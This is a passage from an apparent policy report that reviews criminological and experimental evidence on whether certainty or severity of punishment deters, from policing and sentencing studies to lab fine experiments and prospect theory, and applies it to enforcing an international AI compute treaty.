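Police can raise the risk of being caught in two ways. They can get better at finding offenders after a crime, which Nagin calls acting as "apprehension agents". They can also stand where a crime might happen to deter people from attempting it, which he calls acting as "sentinels".

Nagin thinks sentinels provide most of the deterrence. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests in the studies he cites, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. Better investigations probably make little difference to the risk of arrest either. The most convincing results come from studies of officers whom potential offenders could see, as in London and at the hot spots.

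Arrest statistics almost completely miss the crimes that sentinels prevent. Suppose a neighbourhood offers thieves 100 opportunities. Police are watching 90 of them, where a thief would face a 90 per cent chance of arrest. At the other ten, the chance is 10 per cent. Sensible thieves take only those ten, and police make one arrest. The recorded arrest rate is 10 per cent, although the average risk across all 100 opportunities is 82 per cent. For this reason, Nagin warns against using arrests per reported crime to measure the risk that deters people.

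A sentinel can also deprive the offender of the gain, which a detective usually cannot. An officer who stops a car thief at the kerb recovers the car as well as making an arrest. Deterring a violation by making it likely to fail is called *denial*, as opposed to deterrence by punishment afterwards. The policing studies do not show how much of the effect came from each, since a thief who avoids a guarded street may fear prison or may expect to go home without a car. In Brown and Reynolds's version of Becker's model, certainty has extra force because an offender who is caught loses the gain.

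### Danish taxpayers

Tax evasion is in some ways a better comparison for treaty violations than car theft, because the potential violator has to declare something and an authority decides whether to check it. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

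Evasion depended most on who reported the income. It was close to zero on income reported by third parties, such as employers and banks, who can tell the tax authority what they have paid someone, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Previous audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported. That makes sense if people already expected the authority to notice a missing salary.

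Taxpayers received audits and letters at random, so the rise in self-reported income is good evidence that a greater risk of detection deters. The comparison between income with and without third-party reports is weaker evidence because those reports were not assigned at random. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in ways unrelated to detection, such as how they feel about taxes. Auditors also miss some evasion, especially where money leaves no record, so the true gap between the two kinds of income could be larger than the measured one.

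The result helps explain why so many people in the United States pay their taxes even though, as Polinsky and Shavell found, audits are rare and penalties mild. The audit rate is a poor measure of the risk of being caught leaving out a salary that an employer has already reported, because the tax authority can find the discrepancy by comparing two records. Kleven and colleagues show that an authority can make detection very likely without inspecting many people if someone with no reason to lie keeps a record of the same facts. A chip manufacturer's sales records might provide such a check for a compute treaty, if the government that wants to cheat doesn't control the manufacturer.

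### Apprehension and the later links

Criminologists often summarise this evidence by saying that certainty deters more than severity. Nagin thinks this summary is too broad, because almost all the evidence concerns arrest, which comes before prosecution, conviction and sentencing. He therefore restates the finding to say that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of the legal consequences that follow.

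In Becker's equation, it should make no difference which link becomes stronger, since raising any of the probabilities by 10 per cent raises their product by 10 per cent. It does make a difference if arrest is costly in itself. Suppose an offender has a 20 per cent chance of arrest, which would cost them 500 in lost work and reputation, and half of those arrested then pay a fine of 1,000. The expected cost of offending is

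0.2 × (500 + 0.5 × 1,000) = 200

In this example, a 10 per cent increase in the chance of arrest raises the offender's expected loss from 200 to 220. A 10 per cent increase in either the chance of conviction or the fine raises it only to 210, so the two would deter a risk-neutral offender equally. If offenders think roughly this way, evidence about arrests is a poor guide to whether more reliable courts would deter crime.

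The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, popularised Nagin's conclusion in a short list for policymakers, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The list calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment" and adds that there is no evidence that a greater likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. Nagin is more cautious. He says that the research on policing and on perceptions of risk does not address policies that make imprisonment after arrest more certain, whereas NIJ's wording could easily suggest that researchers have looked for such an effect and ruled it out.

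People would have little reason to fear an arrest if nothing unpleasant ever followed it, so NIJ goes too far when it also states that the certainty of being caught deters people and the fear of being punished does not. Nagin makes this point with an experiment on people who had not paid court fines. The imminent threat of jail persuaded many of them to pay, even though the stay would have been short. The researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin remarks that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. The policing studies provide almost no evidence on the corresponding link for a treaty, the response probability.

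### HOPE and its replication

The best-known attempt to build a programme on certain, swift and mild punishment began in Honolulu in 2004. Offenders on probation live in the community under supervision and must follow rules such as staying off drugs and keeping appointments. In Honolulu, as in many places, probationers could break these rules repeatedly with no consequence, until an officer lost patience and a judge sent them to prison for years. Judge Steven Alm replaced this with a programme called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). Probationers heard a clear warning at the start and took frequent random drug tests. Each violation led promptly to a short stay in jail, usually a few days.

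Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported the first results in 2009, from a trial that randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or to ordinary probation. Over a year, police arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47 per cent of the others. In the HOPE group, 13 per cent of drug tests were positive, compared with 46 per cent in the other group. Many other American courts adopted similar programmes.

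The federal government then paid for a larger test with about 1,500 probationers in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that the programme made little difference to new arrests overall, so a court that adopts HOPE today should not expect the results seen in Honolulu.

What went wrong is harder to identify because HOPE changed several things at once. Violations became more likely to be discovered and more likely to be punished, and the punishment was faster and usually milder. HOPE also included a formal warning and, in Honolulu, a judge who believed in the programme. Any of these could have produced the first results. The comparison group matters too, because ordinary probation in Honolulu had let many violations pass. HOPE was therefore a large change there, and would have been a smaller one in a county that already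 responded to most violations.

New arrests are also an indirect measure of what HOPE was meant to deter, because a programme could deter the violations it monitors and still leave arrests unchanged. Random drug tests make it more likely that a probationer who takes drugs will be caught, but they don't change the odds of being caught for burglary. HOPE could reduce burglary only indirectly, for example if someone who stopped using drugs no longer needed the money.

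So the replication barely weakens the evidence from London or the hot-spot experiments, where police changed the risk of being caught for the same crimes that researchers counted. It does weaken the broader belief that prompt, reliable and mild penalties will change behaviour wherever authorities introduce them. Many probationers have addictions, and some may keep breaking the rules even when they know that a test is coming and that jail will follow.

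## Evidence on harsher penalties

When crime falls after a legislature lengthens prison sentences, the cause may be deterrence or incapacitation, since offenders stay locked up for longer. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) cites an estimate by Levitt that releasing one prisoner is associated with about 15 more crimes a year, but that figure combines both effects. Only the deterrent effect could carry over to most treaty penalties, because economic sanctions leave a government able to break the rules again.

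Crime rates also affect penalties, just as they affect police numbers. Legislatures tend to lengthen sentences when crime is rising, which can make harsher penalties look useless or even harmful.

Daniel Kessler and Levitt tried to isolate deterrence by studying a 1982 California law that added years to repeat offenders' sentences. Someone who would have served three years anyway is in prison for those years with or without the added time, so a fall in crime soon after the law should be due to deterrence. Some crime rates did fall by 4 per cent. But Cheryl Webster and colleagues later pointed out that Kessler and Levitt had used figures for every other year. In the full series, the fall began before the law took effect.

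More recent studies follow individual offenders who face different penalties for reasons that have little to do with their own behaviour.

### California's third strike

Under California's 1994 "three strikes" law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony. Prisoners had to serve 80 per cent of the sentence before parole could begin.

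Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared two groups of offenders who had stood trial for a second strike. Courts convicted one group of the strike and the other of a lesser offence that did not count as one. If the difference between those verdicts is partly luck, the groups are similar but face very different threats of punishment. The people convicted of the strike may have done something worse, so Helland and Tabarrok made the same comparison in states without a three-strikes law.

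*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) summarises evidence that offenders with two strikes committed about 20 per cent less crime. That is a real deterrent effect, but the expected sentence rose from about 60 months to at least 260, an increase of some 330 per cent. The elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length is therefore only about −0.06.

Lee and McCrary also cite Radha Iyengar, whose estimates for the same law imply an elasticity of about −0.10. As Stigler would have expected, Iyengar also found that offenders with two strikes who offended again were more likely to commit a violent crime, because a third strike brought the same sentence whether the felony was minor or violent.

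### The eighteenth birthday

In Florida, juvenile courts handle most offences that people commit before they turn 18, and adult courts handle the rest. The expected sentence is about 230 per cent longer in adult courts. A young person's earnings, friends and temperament may change between 17 and 19, but they change gradually, so a sudden drop in offending at the 18th birthday would be a response to the harsher courts.

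Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 young people whom police had arrested at least once before the age of 17. For each week after the 17th birthday, they calculated what share of those not yet arrested again were arrested for a serious crime. The share fell gradually from about 0.5 per cent a week at 17 to about 0.25 per cent at 18, with hardly any drop at the 18th birthday. They estimate that the odds of arrest fell by 1.8 per cent at that point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and they can rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. Dividing 11 by 230 gives an elasticity no stronger than −0.05. When they add a model of how young offenders weigh the future, the strongest elasticity that fits the data is −0.13.

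The result is informative because adult prosecution became much more likely at 18. The proportion facing formal adult charges jumped from about 20 per cent just before the birthday to between 60 and 70 per cent just after it. Police might have let minors off for offences that would get an adult arrested, which would hide a real fall in crime at 18. Lee and McCrary therefore counted only crimes such as robbery and burglary, where an officer is unlikely to release a suspect for being young.

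The Florida records also show how easily incapacitation can be mistaken for deterrence. People arrested just after turning 18 were less likely to be arrested again within 30 days than people arrested just before, probably because more of them were locked up. Annual statistics would show 18-year-olds committing fewer crimes, and a researcher could attribute the drop to the threat of adult prison. An earlier study by Levitt used annual state-level figures and found a much stronger elasticity for violent crime, about −0.40.

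These findings don't apply to teenagers with no arrests, who may have been deterred already. They also depend on young people knowing that the courts get harsher at 18. Lee and McCrary think those with a previous arrest are more likely than others to know this.

### A pardon with a condition attached

The strongest evidence that longer sentences deter crime comes from Italy. In 2006, when prisons were badly overcrowded, parliament passed a pardon that took up to three years off most sentences, and almost 22,000 people were released on 1 August. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had cancelled.

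Two people with the same original sentence could therefore leave prison on the same day but face different penalties for a serious new crime. The one who had entered prison a year later had a year more left to serve, and so faced an extra year for such a crime. Drago and colleagues treat the date of entry as close to random. Among people with the same original sentence, those with more time remaining were similar to those with less in age, education and type of crime, but were somewhat more likely to be Italian.

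Of 20,950 released prisoners followed for seven months, 11.5 per cent returned to prison. Each additional month of threatened prison time reduced the chance of returning by 0.16 percentage points. The return rate was 12.9 per cent among those whose remaining sentence was shorter than typical for their original sentence, and 10.2 per cent among those whose remaining sentence was longer than typical.

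To turn this into an elasticity, Drago and colleagues estimate the sentence a released prisoner expected for a new crime by adding the average original sentence, 39 months, to the average remaining time, 14.5 months. One extra month is an increase of about 1.9 per cent on the 53.5-month total. A drop of 0.16 points from 11.5 is a fall of about 1.4 per cent. Dividing the fall by the increase gives an elasticity of −0.74.

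That elasticity is less reliable than the 0.16 it is calculated from. If prisoners expected a new crime to bring only half their original sentence, the same data would give an elasticity of about −0.47. Measuring reoffending over a year instead of seven months would give roughly −0.45, because more people reoffend in a year and the same effect is divided by a larger number.

Everyone who faced an extra month of threatened prison time had also served one month less in prison, and the data cannot separate the two effects. If time in prison makes people more likely to reoffend, early release explains part of the drop in reoffending. Drago and colleagues assume that time served has no effect, and cite a study from the American state of Georgia in which longer stays reduced reoffending. If longer stays have the same effect in Italy, the threat deterred more than they estimate.

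The effect was about the same for younger and older people and for property and violent offenders. But it almost disappeared among those whose original sentence was longer than 69 months, who are the people severe penalties are usually meant for.

### What the extra years cost

The elasticities differ by more than a factor of ten, and the kind of threat may explain some of the difference. Each Italian prisoner knew exactly how many extra months they faced, and the time was short enough to imagine. The California law added more than 16 years to a sentence of about five years, but most of those added years would matter little to someone who gives little weight to the distant future.

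Longer sentences reduce the total time people spend in prison only if the elasticity is more negative than −1. Otherwise, people who still offend serve more extra time than deterred people avoid. The last column of the table shows the calculated effect of making sentences 10 per cent longer without changing the chance of conviction.

| Study | Change in the threat | Change in offending | Elasticity | Total time in prison if sentences rise 10% |
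|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helland and Tabarrok, California | From about 5 years to more than 21 | Down about 20% | About −0.06 | Up about 9% |
| Lee and McCrary, Florida | Sentences about 230% longer | Down 1.8%, indistinguishable from zero | No stronger than −0.13 | Up at least 9% |
| Drago and colleagues, Italy | One extra month | Down 0.16 points, from 11.5% | −0.74 over seven months, about −0.45 over a year | Up 2% to 5% |

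A change as large as California's adds many years of imprisonment for each person it deters. Suppose courts would have convicted 100 of these offenders without the law. They would have served about 500 years in total. If the law deters 20 of them, the other 80 serve at least 1,733 years. The law then adds more than 60 years of imprisonment for each person deterred. Those years prevent some crimes by incapacitation, but fewer as the prisoners grow old. Nagin reports that Helland and Tabarrok themselves concluded that crime prevention could not justify such long sentences.

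None of this proves that certainty has the larger elasticity. The Italian figure is stronger than any of the policing elasticities, but those measure the response to police numbers rather than to the chance of being caught. No study here measures how the same offenders respond to equal percentage changes in certainty and severity. Lee and McCrary come closest, but only in their model, where a certainty elasticity of −0.25 would fit the Florida data if young offenders care so little about the future that sentence length barely matters to them.

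### The death penalty

Research on the death penalty, the most severe punishment, does not provide clear evidence on whether severity deters. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Nagin, reviewed more than three decades of research on executions and homicide. Some researchers had concluded that each execution saves many lives, some that executions increase homicide, and some that they make no difference. The committee concluded that this research does not show which of them is right, and advised against using it to make policy.

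One reason is that the studies should have compared execution with the alternative, a long prison term, often for life, but mostly left those prison terms out. Researchers also had to assume how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution, with almost no evidence. Even an expert would struggle to estimate that risk. Of the people American courts had sentenced to death since 1976, states had executed only about 15 per cent.

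NIJ tells policymakers that there is no proof that the death penalty deters criminals. That is accurate, but the evidence does not rule out a deterrent effect either, so the finding does not help either side of the argument about certainty and severity.

### Fines in the laboratory

Experimenters can raise a fine and lower its probability so that the expected penalty stays the same, a comparison missing from field studies. Several such experiments have found that severity deters more than certainty.

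In *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, Anderson and Stafford (2003) used a public-goods game, in which each player can put money into a common fund that benefits the whole group. Players who keep their money still share in the fund, so everyone is tempted to free-ride. Anderson and Stafford added a fine for free-riding and varied its size and probability. Players contributed more when the expected fine was higher, and the size of the fine affected them more than its probability. This was true whether people played the game once or repeatedly.

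Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, gave people a simpler decision, with no group involved. In each of 30 rounds, students at the University of Queensland chose whether to pay to comply with a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. They first chose between safer and riskier lotteries, which let Friesen measure their attitude to risk. She paid them about 30 Australian dollars on average, based on a randomly chosen lottery and a randomly chosen round.

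Most of the rounds made compliance cost more than the expected fine. An example with stakes of about the right size shows why. Suppose a student has 21 dollars and compliance costs 5. A fine of 20 with a probability of 20 per cent costs 4 on average, and so does a fine of 8 at 50 per cent. A risk-neutral student would violate under either. A student whose utility is the square root of their money compares

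complying: √16 = 4.00

20 at 20 per cent: 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √21 ≈ 3.87

8 at 50 per cent: 0.5 × √13 + 0.5 × √21 ≈ 4.09

and complies when the fine is large and rare, but violates when it is small and frequent.

The 139 students behaved much like this. Friesen classed 83 per cent of them as risk averse and only 4 per cent as risk-loving. She made ten comparisons in which inspections became more likely, the expected fine stayed the same, and compliance cost more than that fine. Compliance fell significantly in six, rose significantly in one, and did not change significantly in the other three. On average, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point and reducing the fine to match lowered compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. About a third of the students made at least one obvious mistake, such as paying to comply when no inspection was possible, but leaving them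 out did not change the main result.

The results were mixed when compliance cost less than the expected fine. This is unsurprising because, in theory, only people who like risk would choose not to comply in those rounds, and Friesen's experiment had five such participants.

In *Theft and Deterrence*, Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser (2011) let high school and college students steal real money from each other anonymously. Both the chance of being caught and the penalty reduced stealing, and certainty had more effect when the penalty was larger. This is consistent with students responding to the expected penalty, since raising the chance of being caught by ten percentage points adds 1 to the expected penalty when the penalty is 10, and 10 when it is 100. In another experiment, participants reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz. When the chance of a check was only 1 per cent, changing the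 penalty made no apparent difference to cheating, but more checking reduced it. At such a low chance, the expected penalty is small unless the penalty itself is huge, so this is weak evidence against severity in general.

### Why laboratory and field disagree

Becker's own explanation would be that offenders like risk and students do not. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety tested this in 1995 by running a price-fixing game with students and prisoners. Friesen reports that the students responded more to larger fines and the prisoners to a higher chance of detection, which fits Becker's explanation. But when Block and Gerety asked both groups to choose between hypothetical gambles, they found no difference in their attitudes to risk. Friesen adds that nobody had repeated the comparison when she wrote.

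Christoph Engel and Nagin (2015) tested Becker's explanation more directly, in an experiment that removed the influence of impatience and the stigma of arrest and left only attitudes to risk. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, consistent with the theory. Those who liked risk responded more to certainty only when sanctions were frequent and heavy enough that offending lost money on average, and not when it made a profit or broke even. Most people who commit a crime for money presumably expect to gain from it, so a taste for risk is a poor explanation of why certainty seems to matter more outside the lab. Impatience and stigma look like more promising explanations.

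Participants in Friesen's laboratory experiment pay any fine within an hour or two, whereas a burglar given a longer sentence serves the extra years at the end. The fine is the only consequence of being caught, so stigma plays no part. Participants also know the exact odds of being caught. Outside the laboratory, a potential offender may never hear that the legislature has doubled a sentence.

Friesen's design also lets students who are caught violating keep the money they saved by not complying, so they lose only the fine. In Brown and Reynolds's model, losing that gain favours certainty. Certainty might have done better if Friesen had charged caught students the compliance cost on top of the fine.

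The experiments are good evidence that most people fear a rare large fine more than a frequent small one when the odds are known, the fine is immediate and a violator keeps the gain. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an extra year in prison would deter a burglar more than an extra patrol.

Friesen thinks students may be the better guide to fraud, traffic offences and breaches of regulations, partly because many of them will become the managers who make such decisions. She cites a 2005 study of American plants that lends this some support. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that recent fines did more than inspections to make the plants obey water-pollution rules. But they recorded only whether the regulator had fined any firm in the past year, and other plants can learn from a fine that the regulator is willing to act, as well as how much a violation costs. The plants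 may have raised their estimate of the response probability, which is part of certainty.

### Longer sentences and first penalties

Longer sentences deter some people, so "severity does not deter" is a poor summary of the evidence. Two of the three individual-level studies found a clear effect, and the Florida result is compatible with a small one. At the sentence lengths American legislatures have debated, the effect looks small relative to the extra punishment.

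Nearly all the field evidence concerns additions to penalties that were already substantial. California's three-strikes law, for example, raised the sentence faced by someone with two strikes from about five years to more than 21. Researchers rarely see a serious offence go from no penalty to a moderate one, because few places leave serious offences unpunished. Nagin describes a rare exception, unpaid court fines, where the threat of even a short stay in jail was effective. A low elasticity between five years and 21 therefore cannot show how a government would respond to the first credible sanction for something it could previously do without penalty.

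## Why detection outweighs severity, and which reasons apply to governments

None of the experiments on certainty and severity involved governments, so the criminologists' advice applies to a treaty only if the reasons behind it do. A longer sentence won't deter a burglar who has never heard of it, but a foreign ministry knows the penalties in a treaty it helped write. But if the burglar ignores the sentence because he disregards small chances of disaster, a president might do the same.

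### Distant years in prison

A more severe prison sentence is a longer one, and the extra years come at the end. Suppose a person minds each year in prison 20 per cent less than the year before, because it is further away. If the first year counts as 1, the second counts as 0.8 and the third as 0.64.

| Sentence | Total, counted in first years | Expected penalty at 10% | Expected penalty at 20% |
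|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.36 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 4.46 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 20 years | 4.94 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Without end | 5.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For someone impatient enough, doubling the sentence from five years to ten raises the expected penalty by only a third, while doubling the chance of punishment doubles it. Even an endless sentence with a 10 per cent chance of punishment deters this person less than five years with a 20 per cent chance. Impatience therefore makes this person respond more to certainty than to severity, even without a taste for risk. It also fits the contrast between the Italian and Californian results.

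The explanation applies only where the added punishment comes later. Treaty parties can make a penalty heavier without delaying any of it, for example by cutting off all chip exports to a violator instead of half of them, or by destroying a data centre. Extending trade sanctions is more like lengthening a prison sentence, because the added punishment comes at the end. A leader who expects to leave office in four years may care little about a fifth year of sanctions, which a successor will have to deal with.

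Impatience also matters if the whole penalty starts late. At the same 20 per cent rate, a three-year delay cuts any expected penalty roughly in half, whether the penalty is unlikely but severe or likely but mild. That is a good reason for treaty parties to respond quickly, but it does not favour certainty over severity.

### Ignorance of the penalty

A longer sentence can deter only people who know about it, while anyone passing a police officer on the corner can see the officer. This could explain much of the difference between the results of policing and sentencing studies. Of the possible explanations, it probably applies least well to a treaty, because the parties already know what the treaty says.

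Still, a government can know a treaty's text without knowing what penalty it would face. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, point out that pollution laws usually set only a maximum, leaving agencies and courts to decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Similarly, the MIRI draft allows its Executive Council to order remedies but does not require it to. A government reading the draft would know the range of possible penalties but would have to guess which one, if any, the other parties would choose.

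A government under a treaty might know even less about the detection probability. Enforcement agencies rarely announce the chance of detecting a violation, as Earnhart and Friesen also note, and intelligence services have stronger reasons than environmental regulators to hide what they can see. A burglar can see the patrol but may not know the sentence, whereas a government could have a written penalty clause but little idea of how closely its rivals are watching. Extra detection cannot deter a rival that never learns about it, though it may still catch violations.

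### Learning the risk from experience

People who do not know the risk of punishment estimate it, then revise the estimate based on their own experience and that of people they know. Publicity can therefore raise the perceived certainty of punishment for a while, until experience corrects it. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024), a psychologist's review for a US military project on strategic deterrence, describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences at first. Drivers gradually realised that the true risk was still low, and offending returned to its old level.

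People also tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, so getting caught comes as a surprise. Earnhart and Friesen tested this with environmental managers at American chemical plants. In one hypothetical scenario, a plant received a fine, and the managers learned that the probability and size of any later fine would stay the same. In Becker's model, the first fine should then make no difference, but the managers said they would make more effort to comply.

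Governments would have very few violations to learn from, so each one could greatly change their estimates of the chance of detection. Suppose a government thinks its rival's chance of detecting a violation is either 20 or 80 per cent, and considers the two equally likely, so its best estimate is 50 per cent. If it then hides a small group of chips, its estimate falls to 32 per cent if nobody finds them and rises to 68 per cent if inspectors do.

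A government could therefore use a minor breach to test the inspectors before attempting a major one. Catching minor breaches would matter more than their direct harm suggests, because it would make a major breach look riskier. A government learns less from this test if the major breach would be much easier or harder to detect than the minor one. For example, hiding 50 chips would teach it little about whether it could hide 50,000.

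### Costs that follow from being caught

Nagin's point that an arrest itself harms the person arrested, for example through the loss of a job, is hard to apply to governments. A state has no job to lose, and its leaders may reward the officials who carry out a secret programme. Earnhart and Friesen assume that a record of violations hurts a plant manager's chances of promotion if the firm values compliance. But in a ministry whose leaders have ordered the violation, officials who refuse to take part are the most likely to lose a promotion.

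Governments do face another consequence of being discovered. A rival that finds a secret training run can restart its own training without waiting for a vote, and the violator loses the advantage it hoped to gain from the rival's restraint. This may be the closest equivalent to losing a job after an arrest. How much it deters depends on how close the rivals are. A violator six months ahead may lose a great deal if the race resumes, while one that is almost finished may not care.

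### Gambling to avoid a loss

Becker's explanation, that offenders like risk, did poorly in Engel and Nagin's experiment. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choices between gambles, offers a more complicated account. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, such as their present wealth. They mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

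People's attitude to risk then depends on how likely they think a loss is. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) reports Tversky and Kahneman's finding that participants treated a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to losing 8 for certain, although the average loss is 5. They treated a 95 per cent chance of losing 100 as equivalent to losing 84 for certain, although the average loss is 95. So they would accept a certain loss above the average to avoid an unlikely loss, but would rather risk a likely loss than accept its average for certain.

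The result for unlikely losses suggests that a rare, heavy penalty would deter well. The result for likely losses is more worrying for a treaty. A government that believes it is falling behind might expect to lose 90 units of power or security by complying. If it weighed losses as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, it would cheat even if cheating carried a 95 per cent chance of losing 100. Better detection could not help much, because the penalty would already be 95 per cent likely. A heavier penalty would help, and so would anything that made compliance look less like a defeat.

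The participants were individuals choosing between hypothetical sums, so the numbers should not be applied to a cabinet. But it seems plausible that leaders take larger risks when they think they are losing, and a government in that position would be hard to deter with detection alone.

### Small probabilities

Prospect theory also says that people do not take probabilities at face value. They give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Economists describe this with a *probability weighting function*, which turns the true probability p into the weight w(p) that a person gives it. One common version, due to Drazen Prelec, is

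w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p))

The table applies it to four fines with the same average. The last column multiplies each fine by its weight.

| Fine | True probability | Average fine | Weight | Fine × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 43% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 22% | 219 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 12% | 1,170 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 7% | 7,220 |

On these figures, the Becker proposition is stronger when people overweight small probabilities, because the authority can lower the chance of detection, raise the fine to match, and deter more than before.

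The table leaves out something that works in the other direction. In prospect theory, a fine of 100,000 feels less than ten times as bad as a fine of 10,000. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, work out which effect wins. They consider a violator who gains b and faces a fine of b/p, so that the average fine equals the gain. When p is very small, the violator's net loss if caught is close to b/p. If a loss of x feels as bad as x to the power γ, where γ is less than 1, the threat has a strength proportional to

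w(p) ÷ p^γ

With true probabilities, w(p) equals p and the expression becomes p^(1−γ), which shrinks towards zero as p does, so rare, enormous fines would stop deterring. With Prelec's function and others like it, the weight falls so slowly that the expression grows without limit as p approaches zero, and a large enough fine deters everyone in the model at any probability above zero.

The result holds for several kinds of people, including those who feel rewarded for being honest and those who regret missing the profit from a crime. But it may depend on the model's setup. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006), in *Hang 'em with probability zero*, found plausible cases under prospect theory in which the Becker proposition fails.

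Severe penalties that are very unlikely to be imposed do not seem to eliminate crime in practice. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) call this the Becker paradox and argue that none of the usual explanations resolves it. Offenders' limited wealth and the danger of punishing innocent people may explain why authorities avoid enormous fines, but they cannot explain why people take small risks of disaster when no authority is involved.

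Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's own explanation is that people ignore very small probabilities. They modify Prelec's function so that it still overweights small probabilities, but the weight of a tiny probability falls towards zero faster than the probability itself. If they are right, an authority that kept lowering the chance of detection and raising the penalty would deter more people at first. Once the chance became small enough, potential violators would stop thinking about the penalty, and raising it further would have no effect.

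Insurance provides a close parallel to trading certainty of punishment for severity. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues offered people insurance against losses that became rarer and larger while the average loss stayed the same. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought it, even when the price was fair or subsidised. At those prices, a cautious person in Becker's model would have insured fully at every probability.

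Drivers who run red lights are another example. Avner Bar-Ilan calculated from Israeli data that a driver saves at most a minute by running a light. The risk of a slight injury alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who would give up at least 0.9 days to avoid one, and the driver also risks death. al-Nowaihi and Dhami take this as strong evidence that people ignore small probabilities. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because drivers may know that some people crash at red lights but believe that careful drivers like themselves do not. Drivers may also decide in a second or two, whereas governments planning a data centre usually have much longer.

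Tyler cites a much higher threshold from the criminologist Raymond Paternoster, who estimated that a risk of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with laboratory experiments, in which people gave too much weight to a 5 per cent chance of loss and Friesen's students often complied when the chance of an inspection was low. One difference is that laboratory participants know the odds, while offenders have to guess them.

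The disagreement matters for a treaty that would catch one violation in ten. Doubling the penalty would be well worth doing if governments behave like people in the laboratory, but useless until detection improved if they dismiss any risk below 30 per cent. A government's analysts are less likely than a hurried driver to overlook a 10 per cent risk, but a leader who wants to go ahead can still call it negligible. Of all the reasons for preferring certainty, the tendency to dismiss small risks seems the most likely to apply to governments as well as burglars, at least where the chance of a penalty is very low.

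### Starting from almost nothing

Extra severity may matter more under a treaty than in the sentencing studies, because a treaty penalty may start close to zero. For the impatient offender in the example, the twentieth year in prison counts about 1.4% as much as the first. Studies of very long sentences therefore measure some of the least effective years a legislature can add.

The argument holds even without impatience. Suppose a violator gains 100 and keeps it even if punished, the chance of a penalty is 50 per cent, and the penalty is 10. The expected penalty is 5. Making the penalty certain would raise the expected penalty only to 10, while increasing the penalty to 220 would raise it to 110, enough to deter a risk-neutral violator. Elasticities don't show this difference because they compare equal percentage changes, and a penalty that starts near zero can grow by several thousand per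 cent while a 50 per cent chance can only double.

But the calculation assumes a certainty of 50 per cent. If the parties discover half of all violations and respond to one discovery in 25, the certainty is 2 per cent and a penalty of 220 has an expected value of 4.40. The starting-point argument is strong where violations reliably bring a mild penalty, but weak where they usually bring none.

### Pollution fines

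Firms are a better test of these arguments than street offenders because, like governments, they employ lawyers, plan years ahead, and make decisions through several people. They still differ from governments in that a state above them can enforce the law.

In the Earnhart and Friesen survey, managers responded equally to a larger fine and a more likely one. Becker's model predicts this for risk-neutral people who keep their gain even when caught. The managers fall between Block and Gerety's students, who responded more to severity, and their prisoners, who responded more to certainty. However, the survey asked about hypothetical fines, and none of the managers' plants had been fined in the previous two years.

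Earnhart and Friesen later studied the behavior of chemical plants, using monthly records from 406 large American plants between 1996 and 2001. They compared the solid waste each plant released into water with the amount its permit allowed. They measured certainty by how often federal authorities had recently imposed a sanction on the plant itself or on similar plants in the same state, and severity by the average cost of those sanctions. The table shows whether a change in certainty or in severity reduced pollution more at different starting levels of enforcement.

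| | Sanctions small | Sanctions large |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions rare** | Neither change reduced pollution, and some increased it | More frequent sanctions |
| **Sanctions frequent** | Larger sanctions | Both worked, more frequent sanctions better |

The starting-point argument fits the results for plants where sanctions were frequent but small, since pollution fell when sanctions became larger but not when they became more frequent. It fails where sanctions were both rare and small. An untested treaty would probably begin with rare, small sanctions, and the plant results suggest that its drafters should not expect much from raising the penalty alone. Earnhart and Friesen's 2023 article supports the same conclusion about weak enforcement, and certainty was again more effective when certainty and severity were both high.

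One possible reason more enforcement could increase pollution is that managers take some satisfaction in obeying the law voluntarily, and a small threat takes that away without frightening them. Tyler cites a well-known example of the same idea, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of day-care centres. Parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for being late.

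Managers may also have thought that a regulator with a limited budget would leave them alone after punishing someone else. Governments could reason similarly about an understaffed inspectorate. They could also start to see a treaty violation as acceptable as long as they accept the mild penalty written into the treaty.

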